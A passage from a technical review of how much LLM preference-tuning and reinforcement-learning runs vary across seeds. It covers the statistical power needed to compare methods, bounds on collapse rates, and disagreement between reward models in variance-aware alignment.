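| Bamboogle | 125 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Bamboogle has the largest spread, but it also has by far the fewest questions. Its 2.6 points amount to only about three questions, so chance could account for all of the spread. On 2Wiki the spread is more than three times the ceiling, and on PopQA and HotpotQA it is about twice the ceiling. An SD estimated from five runs is more than 1.5 times the true value only about 5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain these three results. A longer test would reduce the spread on Bamboogle but barely change it on 2Wiki.

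Ma and colleagues attribute the uneven spreads to test size and to the randomness of reinforcement learning. The type of question may also matter. Questions in 2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue need several facts in sequence, so a run that learned to write slightly worse search queries would get many of them wrong.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the ceiling is about 1.7 points for win rates between 30% and 40%. The spread for both Mistral methods is below that. The three SimPO models could therefore be equally good overall and still differ this much in score just because each wrote better answers to different prompts.

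### An occasional bad run

The three 35-billion-parameter runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, an SD of 4.4 points that test size doesn't explain. They used the same data, settings and number of steps, and each model always chose its most probable token, so the difference arose in training. The runs used LoRA, which is also common in preference tuning. But the training was supervised fine-tuning on about 59,000 Greek reasoning examples, with no preferences or reward, so the SD doesn't measure how much preference-tuning runs vary.

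Most of the gap comes from the logic questions. The benchmark averages scores for mathematics, common sense and logic, and the low run scored 36% on logic while the other two scored 56% and 54%. If the three parts count equally, logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points by which this run fell behind. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score averages the share of correct answers in each of these classes. According to *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a change of seed cut one model's share on the true statements from 85% to 17%, because the model had begun to call them unknown. Such a drop in one class lowers the logic score by 22 points and the overall average by 7.5, which is about the gap between the low run and the other two. A shift in the model's threshold for answering "true" could cause this without making the model worse at logic.

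The low run also followed the requested format less often, leaving out the final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Its median reasoning length was similar to theirs, at 148 words compared with 132 and 152.

Two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure than like even scatter, which is also the paper's interpretation. The evidence is moderate: if scores were normally distributed, two of three runs would be this close together, relative to the full range, about 4% of the time. The same calculation for SimPO's three length-adjusted scores gives 31%, which is unremarkable.

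An experiment on data selection gives a further hint. The researchers used a related recipe to train models on all of their reasoning examples, on a quarter chosen for their structure, and on a random quarter. The scores were 69.5, 69.5 and 69.0. With an even scatter of 4.4 points, three single runs would fall within half a point of each other less than 1% of the time. However, a shared seed could also have kept the scores close by giving the runs the same initial adapter weights.

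If the bad run was an occasional failure, the SD of 4.4 points doesn't describe the good runs or the bad one. In that case, a developer would do better to find and discard failed runs than to treat every score as uncertain by that much.

### Offline data, online data and the direction of the weight changes

Offline preference tuning should be more repeatable than online tuning, at least in its effect on the weights. Take two batches of stored preference pairs, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting weights and curvature matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$. After one step on each batch with learning rate $\eta$, the total change is approximately

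$$-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1$$

if batch 1 comes first. In the other order, the last term is $\eta^2H_1g_2$. The main term is the same both ways, so data order matters only through a term in $\eta^2$, which is small when the learning rate is small. Cho and colleagues used learning rates of one millionth or less. In online training, where the policy writes its own data, the gradients themselves depend on the seed, so the runs differ already in the main term.

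A common way to compare two runs is the cosine similarity of their weight changes. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences between each tuned model and the shared starting model, then

$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)=\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|\,\|\Delta_2\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two runs' weight changes is 1 when both runs moved the weights in the same direction and 0 when the directions are perpendicular. With billions of weights, two random directions have a similarity very close to 0. In an April 2025 comparison with three seeds per method, the mean similarity was reportedly about 0.998 for DPO, while values for PPO were as low as 0.2 to 0.3.

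If the two changes are equally long, and each is the sum of a part shared by both runs and a perpendicular part of its own, then the cosine between them is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. A cosine of 0.998 means that only 0.2% of the squared length is specific to the run, while a cosine of 0.25 means that 75% is. PPO runs with a cosine of 0.25 would still be far more similar than expected by chance, but most of each change would be specific to its seed. This fits the argument about stored and self-generated data, although PPO also differs from DPO in other ways, including its critic and clipping.

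Models whose weights moved in similar directions can still behave differently, partly because the cosine doesn't measure how far the weights moved. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that distance can matter. The researchers trained programming models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with verifiable rewards. One version of the reward tested programs only on small inputs, so slow programs could pass, and a stricter version also used large inputs. They then drew a straight line through the weights of the loosely and strictly trained models and tested new models at points along it, including points beyond the two. All the models on the strict side of the loose one differ from it in the same direction, so the cosine between any two of these differences is 1.

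Further along this line, the models produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory and more that gave wrong answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly constant over the middle of the line and well past both ends, but the set of solved problems changed. 47% of the problems were solved at some points on the line but not at others. Neighbouring models shared more than 80% of their solved problems, while models at opposite extremes shared about 55%. Some of this variation is chance in sampling, since each model had ten attempts per problem, but chance wouldn't make the overlap fall steadily with distance. At the far ends, the models often reached their token limit before producing a usable answer.

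Low similarity between two models' weights doesn't prove that the models behave differently. Many changes to a network's weights have almost no effect on its outputs, and Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers reached nearly equal accuracy with quite different weights.

Two LoRA runs with different seeds can start by changing the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both follow the same gradient. LoRA writes the change to a weight matrix as a product $BA$, where $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. The first gradient step changes only $B$, so the weight change is the ordinary gradient step multiplied by the random matrix $A^\top A$. The cosine between the two seeds' weight changes is then roughly the rank of the adapter divided by the width of the layer's input, or 0.008 for rank 32 and width 4,096. The cosines of two methods are therefore comparable only if both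 methods train the same set of weights.

The scores in the table don't show that online training is less repeatable than offline training. SimPO, trained offline, had an SD of 1.4 points, while the two online methods in the search experiment had 0.8. But the experiments also differ in model, reward and benchmark, and AlpacaEval's ceiling alone could account for SimPO's figure. A proper test would compare several offline and several online runs from the same checkpoint on one large benchmark.

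### Starting checkpoint and model size

When a developer repeats the whole pipeline, they also repeat the supervised fine-tuning, so the later training starts from a different model each time. The later training can shrink the differences in score between runs while leaving large differences in behaviour.

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, each on a different set of examples. Each example contained one call to a tool, such as a zoom function, in the first set, two or three calls in the second, and at least four in the third. They then gave all three models the same GRPO training, with the same questions in the same order and a reward only for correct answers.

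| Tool calls in the fine-tuning examples | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO | Tool use before GRPO | Tool use after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.3% | 67.7% | 68% | 75% |
| Two or three | 47.4% | 67.7% | 59% | 21% |
| Four or more | 43.5% | 66.2% | 51% | 5% |

A gap of 16 points in accuracy shrank to 1.4, while a gap of 17 points in how often the models used tools grew to 70. The three sets of examples make these different recipes, so none of these gaps is run-to-run variance. But the analysis in the paper suggests how a small difference between starting checkpoints could have a similar effect. Let $I$ be the probability that the model uses a tool on a given question, $C$ its accuracy when it does and $D$ its accuracy when it doesn't. In an idealised version of the training,

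$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool use rises if $C$ is greater than $D$ and falls if $C$ is smaller. Both accuracies improve during training, but whichever starts higher stays higher. Training from two checkpoints on either side of $C=D$ would therefore increase tool use in one and reduce it in the other, while accuracy rose in both. The formula applies to a single question and leaves out sampling noise, so it offers a mechanism but does not predict the spread between real runs. Measuring that spread would require repeating the reinforcement learning from each checkpoint and comparing the standard deviations.

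Later training may also repair a bad start. In the Greek experiments, a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cut the share of answers missing the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while the share stayed flat in a control with random rewards. The bad fine-tuning run also produced answers without this line, so the same kind of training might have at least partly fixed it.

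The table shows no usable trend with model size. The SDs are 0.7 to 0.8 points at 3 billion parameters, 0.5 to 1.4 at 7 billion and 4.4 at 35 billion, but Melikidze and colleagues' 0.3 for DPO at 8 billion does not fit an upward trend, and the methods and benchmarks also differ between sizes. The largest model also sends each token through 8 of 256 experts, and a small change in the weights could switch a token to a different expert. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* leaves open whether this amplifies the effect of the seed. The learning rate for this model was also at least 200 times higher than the rates used for Mistral, as is usual with adapters.

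The programming experiments at 7 and 32 billion parameters come closer to a fair comparison of model sizes, because they used the same reward and tests. Zheng and colleagues report that the trade-off between speed and correctness persisted across seeds at both sizes. However, the two models came from different families and were fine-tuned differently, so a difference in the spread of their scores could not be attributed to size alone.

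## How many runs does it take to show that one method is better or that runs rarely fail?

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference and on how much scores vary between runs. Suppose an experimenter trains $n$ models with each of two methods, and each method's scores have an SD of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. In a test at the 5% significance level, the measured difference counts as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, since luck lowers the measured value as often as it raises it. To pass 90% of the time, the true difference has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger. The probability of passing is the test's power. Solving for $n$ gives

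$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\text{sig}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference, $z_{\text{sig}}$ is 1.96 for 5% significance, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 1.28 for 90% power or 0.84 for 80%.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies this formula to the SD of 4.4 points among its three Greek fine-tuning runs. The largest effect of any change to the data or recipe was 6.3 points, which would take about 11 runs per method to confirm. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs per method. The researchers did not have the resources for either. They kept only one finding about accuracy, which is based on a pattern across 15 separately trained models with different recipes, not on repeated seeds.

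Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The table gives the runs per method for 90% power at three of the SDs reported so far.

| SD (points) | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (SD-Search, 3B) | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.4 (SimPO, Mistral 7B) | 42 | 11 | 5 |
| 4.4 (Greek fine-tuning, 35B) | 407 | 102 | 46 |

These numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. Estimating $\sigma$ from the same runs requires about one more run per method. An error in $\sigma$ matters far more. The 95% interval for the 4.4-point estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so confirming the 6.3-point effect could take from 3 to about 400 runs per method.

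Verma (2026) does the same calculation for an SD of 5 points and 80% power in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Verma therefore argues that most small gains reported in this field are based on too few runs to support them. The book describes a 5-point gain after three runs as defensible in a table caption but only "suggestive" in the table. "Suggestive" is correct, because with three runs per method, a test has 80% power only for differences of about three SDs, or 15 points here.

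Lowering $\sigma$ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, 4-bit training had about a third of the SD of 16-bit training, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Testing each model more times also lowers $\sigma$, but it reduces only the part that comes from sampling noise.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Researchers have published at least 20 variants of DPO, usually with claims of better results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint from March, compares 20 methods, including plain DPO. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with five seeds per method, for 100 runs. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and Li tested each trained model on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems at temperature 0. Every method used the same data, optimiser,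 learning rate and software framework (OXRL). Settings specific to a variant kept their published defaults.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | SD (points) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.80 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.11 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.8 | 4.31 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
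| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.13 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.12 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods are equal. The usual threshold for a single comparison is 0.05. With 19 comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm at that threshold would be 62% if the comparisons were independent. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. Only SimPO's difference from DPO meets this threshold, and SimPO is the worse of the two. ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, has a p-value of 0.013, five times too high. It is also too high under Holm's less strict correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on.

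Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO and that the choice of loss function makes a difference of only about one point. Five runs per method are too few to support this. At the uncorrected 5% level, the test has 80% power only for differences of at least about two SDs, or 4.6 points given DPO's SD. With the correction, the difference must be about 3.4 SDs, or 7.7 points. The preprint states that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of 0.8 SDs. The actual power at 0.8 SDs is about 20% without the correction and 2% with it, so the corrected test would almost certainly have missed a variant that was truly better than DPO by that much.

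The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from about 1 to 7 points. Allowing for 19 comparisons widens it to roughly −2 to +10, which includes both no advantage and an advantage twice as large as the measured one.

The published means and SDs are also evidence that the variants differ from each other. An analysis of variance tests a group of methods together by comparing the spread of their averages with the spread within each method. Even without the two worst methods, SimPO and AlphaPO, the ratio for the remaining 18 is 5.1, well above the 1.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. The calculation assumes independent runs and similar SDs. The SDs in the table are far from equal, but a ratio this high is still fairly strong evidence that the methods differ. Some of the differences may come from default settings that happened to suit this model and learning rate.

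Showing that two methods are equal takes more runs than showing that they differ. Establishing that a variant is within one point of DPO requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie between −1 and +1. With DPO's SD, reaching 80% power takes about 90 runs per method, even if the true difference is zero.

More runs would have been affordable. The 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, and Li puts the price at about $3 per GPU-hour. Detecting a difference of 0.8 SDs with 80% power takes 26 runs per method, or about 49 with the Bonferroni correction. Running all 20 methods 49 times each would take 980 runs and cost about $900, not including the cost of testing the models. At 7 billion parameters, where one DPO run took about six hours, the same number of runs would cost about 20 times as much.

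### A seed that never reached the data

Li discovered after the main experiments that many supposedly different runs were copies of each other. DistributedSampler, a component of the neural network library PyTorch, shuffles the training examples and divides them among GPUs. It uses its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer sets another value, and OXRL never passed it the training seed. Li's DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters trained all of the model's weights, so the seed could have changed only the data order. The model scored exactly 51.18% with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456.

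The 7-billion-parameter runs trained LoRA adapters, which do start from random values. Two seeds again gave identical scores, so the seed probably didn't change the adapters' starting values either.

This fault is dangerous because an SD of zero looks like perfect repeatability. Li suspects that it affects other studies with distributed training, and Melikidze and colleagues avoided it only by explicitly shuffling their data according to the seed. A quick check is to compare the training losses of two seeds after the first few steps. If they match to the last digit, the seed isn't affecting training.

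After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each.

| Method | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
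| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

These SDs are about a fifth higher than the preprint's because the preprint divides by the number of runs rather than the number of runs minus one. On a test of this size, luck with individual questions could account for up to 1.4 points of SD. Only KTO and SimPO have higher SDs than that, and three runs are too few to be sure that their true SDs are above 1.4.

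All five methods had scored higher before the fix than they did on average afterwards, SimPO by 4.8 points. They had all trained on the same data order, which may have been a lucky one. Holding the data order constant hides its influence on the scores but doesn't remove it.

Two runs are too few to support Li's suggestion that training becomes less stable as models grow. Li reports an SD of 2.01 points for DPO at 3 billion parameters, which is half the gap between the two runs' scores of 16.45 and 12.43. The usual sample SD formula gives 2.84, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 91 points. The first score is also identical to the score from before the fix, so it may come from the old run.

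According to Li, 12 of the 20 methods in the table had final losses that were identical to the last byte across all five seeds, because of the same fault. Identical losses should mean identical models, so those 12 methods should have an SD of zero. But every method in the table has an SD of at least 0.60, and plain DPO has one of 2.27. The preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The most likely explanation is that the losses and the scores come from different sets of runs. SimPO's score before the fix was 43.44, 2.5 SDs above its mean in the table of 20. No value in a set of five can be more than 1.79 SDs from the set's mean, so none of the five SimPO runs in the table can have produced that score. The means for SimPO, DPO, KTO and IPO are also within 0.7 points of the means after the fix. Rounding differences during testing are a weaker explanation, because Yuan and colleagues measured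 their SD of about 1 point on a smaller test with longer answers.

The p-values are still valid if the scores come from runs with working seeds, but if some methods' five runs were copies of one model, the p-values for those methods don't measure variation in training.

### Pairing runs by seed

Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more sensitive. If a data order helps both methods, subtracting one score from the other for each seed cancels its effect. Let $c$ be the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. The difference within a pair then has a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-c)$, and the number of runs needed per method is multiplied by $1-c$ compared with unpaired runs. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs, while a negative correlation increases it.

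It isn't clear how large these correlations are in preference tuning. In Li's runs after the fix, DPO and KTO rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.85), while DPO and SimPO moved in opposite directions (−0.98). Neither correlation is significant, because with three seeds it would have to exceed 0.997 in magnitude. Pairing should work best for offline methods, where a shared seed can give both methods the same batches in the same order. In online training, the two policies soon generate different text, so a shared seed gives the runs less in common.

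Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used paired seeds throughout *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a study of what a model can learn without any feedback about correctness. They trained OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO, and in many runs a coin flip decided each answer's reward. This isn't preference tuning, but the same statistical methods apply.

Mao and colleagues compared two conditions with an exact permutation test. If the conditions are equivalent, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test tries every way of assigning plus and minus signs to the observed differences, and the p-value is the share of assignments whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. The test doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which makes it useful when some runs fail badly.

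The drawback is that the p-value has a lower limit. With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ assignments. When all the differences have the same sign, at least two of these assignments are as extreme as the observed one, so the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^n$.

| Paired seeds | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

With only five pairs of runs, a two-sided sign test or signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.05, however large the effect. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in pretraining, both of which scored 3.5% on an arithmetic test. After training with rewards for correct answers, the later checkpoint scored higher on all four seeds, by 26 points on average, but the p-value was 0.125. For two checkpoints of another model, the difference was 91.5 points over two seeds,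 with a p-value of 0.5. A difference that large is hard to doubt, so the high p-value reflects the small number of runs. A paired t-test can give much lower p-values from the same number of runs, but only because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, which a handful of runs can't confirm.

The same limit applies to Li's comparison. There are 252 ways to divide ten unpaired runs into two groups of five, so the p-value from a permutation test can't be lower than 2/252, or about 0.008, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Even SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points meets that threshold only because the t-test assumes normality. With six runs per method, a permutation test could have met it without that assumption.

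Mao and colleagues used 32 seeds per condition, which let them separate the size of the score changes from their average direction. In one condition, the prompts were a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens. In the other, they were random tokens alone. The model started at 20.5% in both. Its score changed by an average of 12.6 points, up or down, with the instruction and 1.1 points without it, a difference that survived correction for all 290 exploratory tests in the study. But when gains and losses could cancel out, the average change was −3.0 points with the instruction and −0.1 without it (p = 0.33). Of the 32 runs with the instruction, four gained more than 10 points, with the best reaching 68.5%, and eight ended at 5% or below. Reporting only the best run would have made the training method appear to work.

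The best score also rises with the number of runs, so comparing best results favors a method with eight seeds over one with four. Mao and colleagues point this out about their own plots, which use eight seeds for random rewards and four for correct rewards.

Mao and colleagues also avoid counting the same seed more than once. When they tested five seeds at each of three checkpoints, they averaged each seed's results over the checkpoints and counted five observations instead of 15, because runs that share a seed may not be independent. A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the tests included in it. They had already chosen their learning rate after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, and they say that no correction accounts for such choices.

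### Bounding a failure rate

The question for dependability is often how likely a run is to fail badly, and averages are little help with that. Suppose an experimenter decides in advance what counts as a collapse and then sees none in five runs. If each run collapses with probability $p$, the chance of five clean runs is $(1-p)^5$. At $p=0.45$, that chance is still 5%. So five clean runs rule out collapse rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence, and nothing lower. In general, $n$ clean runs give an upper bound of

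$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is above 20 or so.

| Clean runs | Highest collapse rate still plausible | Chance of seeing no collapse if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | below 0.01% |

To show that the collapse rate is at most 5%, an experimenter needs 59 runs with no collapses, or 93 runs if one collapses. At Li's training times and prices, 59 DPO runs would cost about $50 at 1.5 billion parameters and $1,000 at 7 billion, which is affordable for a study of a small model but not a large one. The bound applies only to the training recipe tested, so changing the model, learning rate or dataset requires a new set of runs.

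Observed failures leave just as much uncertainty. One of the three Greek fine-tuning runs was bad, and the 95% interval for a rate of one in three is 1% to 91%. Mao and colleagues had a checkpoint from which four of eight random-reward runs gained more than 10 points, and their interval for that rate is 16% to 84%. (They use two-sided intervals, which are a little wider: no events in five runs gives an upper limit of 52%, and none in 32 gives 11%.)

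Showing that a new method reduces the failure rate is even harder. Confirming a drop from 20% to 5% with 80% power takes about 75 runs per method. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues rewarded either correct or incorrect answers for the first 50 steps, then switched to random rewards. Three of the five runs that started with rewards for correct answers gained more than 10 points, while none of the five that started with rewards for incorrect answers did, but the exact paired test gave a p-value of 0.25.

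### What deep reinforcement learning learned about seeds

Researchers who train agents to play games or control simulated robots met these problems years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a few of the splits will look like a real difference even when the scores are spread evenly. A researcher with only five runs of each method can't tell whether a difference comes from the methods or from the same kind of chance grouping.

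*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends reporting intervals instead of single averages. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A few extreme runs can't distort this mean, which makes it a good measure of typical performance but a poor measure of dependability. If two of 20 runs collapse, both fall in the bottom quarter and are left out of the average.

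Faster simulators now make it practical to run more seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how their confidence intervals narrowed as they added seeds in *CRAX*, a benchmark for training simulated robots under safety constraints. The intervals shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten. The formula for the interval produces this pattern for any normally distributed score, so the pattern is little evidence about their tasks. The half-width is 2.5 SDs with three runs, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with 20. The point where the curve flattens is therefore a poor guide to how many seeds are enough. Ten seeds are far too few to detect a difference of half an SD between two methods, even though an eleventh would narrow the interval only slightly.

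### When a single run is enough

Verma argues that a single run is enough for measurements whose noise is visible within that run. The example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens that the main model then accepts or rejects. Verma measured the average number of tokens accepted across many prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was 0.082, and the result changed by only 1.6 points across sampling temperatures, so Verma put the uncertainty at about 2 points without running a second seed.

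This works because the claim is about finished models. Variation between prompts doesn't show what another training run would have produced, and Verma does not accept a single run as evidence for a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning or for any claim that a method is stable. Verma later retracted an early finding, based on one seed, that 4-bit training matched the quality of 16-bit training.

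By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to know whether a particular model is safe to release should test that model thoroughly. Other runs of its training recipe are relevant only if the developer plans to use the recipe again.

A single run per method can also settle a comparison if the gap is much larger than any plausible SD. At 7 billion parameters, Li effectively had one run of each method, and SimPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points and DPO by 2.0. If the SD is 0.75 points, as it was for DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, single runs of two equally good methods differ by more than 2.1 points about 5% of the time. Chance could then explain SimPO's lead over DPO, but not its lead over supervised fine-tuning. But SimPO's SD at 1.5 billion parameters was 2.2 points, and either method's SD may be different at 7 billion.

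A single collapse is enough to prove that a recipe can collapse, but after one clean run the collapse rate could still be as high as 95%.

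## How far do reward models trained on the same preferences disagree?

In RLHF, the reward model is trained in a separate run, so a developer who repeats the whole recipe tunes the policy against a slightly different reward model each time. The average benchmark accuracy of Melikidze and colleagues' reward models had a standard deviation of only about one point across seeds. But the policy learns from the scores of individual answers, and two equally accurate reward models can score the same answer very differently.

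Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measured this disagreement with ten reward models that share one network and differ only in their reward heads. They trained one full reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B-it, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, attached nine more reward heads and trained only those heads, which have 2,048 weights each. They describe the ten models as independent and identically trained, but ten separately trained networks would probably disagree more.

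They used all ten heads to score the preferred answers from four parts of RewardBench, then calculated the variance of the ten scores for each answer. The variances ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in every part, so the SD for a typical answer was about 2 points. This SD describes the raw scores of single answers, which have no fixed zero, so it is less alarming than the same SD in the gap between two answers would be.

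### The arbitrary constant

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding any number $C(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt $x$ changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. Two reward models might score two answers like this:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Gap | Chance that people prefer answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
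| Model B | −1 | −3 | 2 | 88% |

The two scores for answer 1 have a variance of 8, in the middle of the range that Banerjee and Gopalan report, yet the models agree completely. Subtracting each model's average for the prompt leaves 1 and −1 for both models. A policy tuned against either model would have the same optimum, because the constant difference between their scores cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one.

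The published range of 3 to 14 comes from raw scores, without this centring, so it doesn't measure how much the heads really disagree. Banerjee and Gopalan also looked at the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, where the constant cancels, and plotted histograms of its variance across the ten heads. These variances are not all zero, so the heads do differ by more than a constant. But the text doesn't give their mean or median, or report how often two heads ranked a pair differently.

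The raw spread between heads may considerably overstate how much they disagree. A head learns only from differences between the network's representations of two answers, so training does little to correct the part of its random starting weights that responds to the prompt alone. Training was also short. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), the extended study, reports that the heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and then declined. With the AdamW optimiser used in the study, this schedule moves a weight by roughly 0.01 at most. PyTorch's default for a layer of this width starts each weight at random between −0.022 and 0.022. If the heads started that way, much of the raw spread could be left over from the starting values.

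### Noisy rewards and the variance-aware penalty

Banerjee and colleagues argue that noise in the reward makes policies overfit. They model each score as the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, whose variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ differs between answers. A policy that maximises the noisy score moves towards answers that score well partly by luck. They compare two policies that can move only a limited distance from the reference model. The first is penalised equally for changes to any answer's probability, while the second is penalised more when the answer's score is uncertain. They prove that the second policy is never more likely than the first to end up worse than the reference model.

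For example, suppose the reference model gives equal probability to three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model's errors on them have standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The ordinary policy is worse than the reference model whenever the worst answer outscores the best, which happens 26% of the time. The cautious policy is worse than the reference model 20% of the time. If all the errors had the same standard deviation, the two policies would be equally risky.

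In practice, Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by the variance:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

They give the optimum as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $\exp(\hat r/\beta\sigma^2)$, rescaled to add up to one. This can't be right, because it depends on the arbitrary constant. Take $\beta=1$ and two answers with scores of 2 and 1 and variances of 4 and 1. The exponents are 0.5 and 1, which favours the second answer. Subtracting 3 from both scores changes the exponents to −0.25 and −2, which favours the first. The derivation divides the objective by $\sigma^2$ as though it were the same for every answer. The exact optimum is

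$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\right)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and absorbs any constant in the scores.

The experiments don't rely on the faulty formula, but the constant still affects them because Banerjee and colleagues calculate $\sigma^2$ from the raw scores of the ten heads. If the heads' scores on a prompt differ only by a constant, $\sigma^2$ rises for every answer, and the policy learns less from that prompt even though the heads agree on how the answers compare.

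The 2024 study used PPO to tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, four times on the scores of each head. A larger reward model then evaluated the policies. GPT-2 averaged 0.19 before tuning, the variance-aware policies averaged 0.22 with a variance of 0.012, and the ordinary ones averaged 0.34 with a variance of 0.06. The penalty thus reduced the variance but removed most of the improvement over GPT-2. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance-aware policies were also more likely to score below GPT-2's average (about 39%, compared with 27% for the ordinary ones).

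The 2025 results for GPT-2 look much better. With 80 policies per method, the means were similar (0.34 with the new penalty and 0.31 without), but the penalty runs had a variance of 0.012 rather than 0.076, and 5% of their policies were worse than the reference model, compared with 29% without the penalty. Banerjee and colleagues also adjusted $\beta$ so that both methods moved about equally far from the reference model. But this time every run used the average of the ten heads as its reward, so the spread comes from randomness in PPO, whereas the theorem is about the risk of drawing a bad reward model by chance.

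They also tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on ratings from three large language models. Each rater gave a range for how people would judge the style of a text. The training reward was a random number from this range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The variance between policies was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the new penalty. However, both methods started with the same $\beta$, and a range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the variance-aware runs may have had a much stronger penalty.

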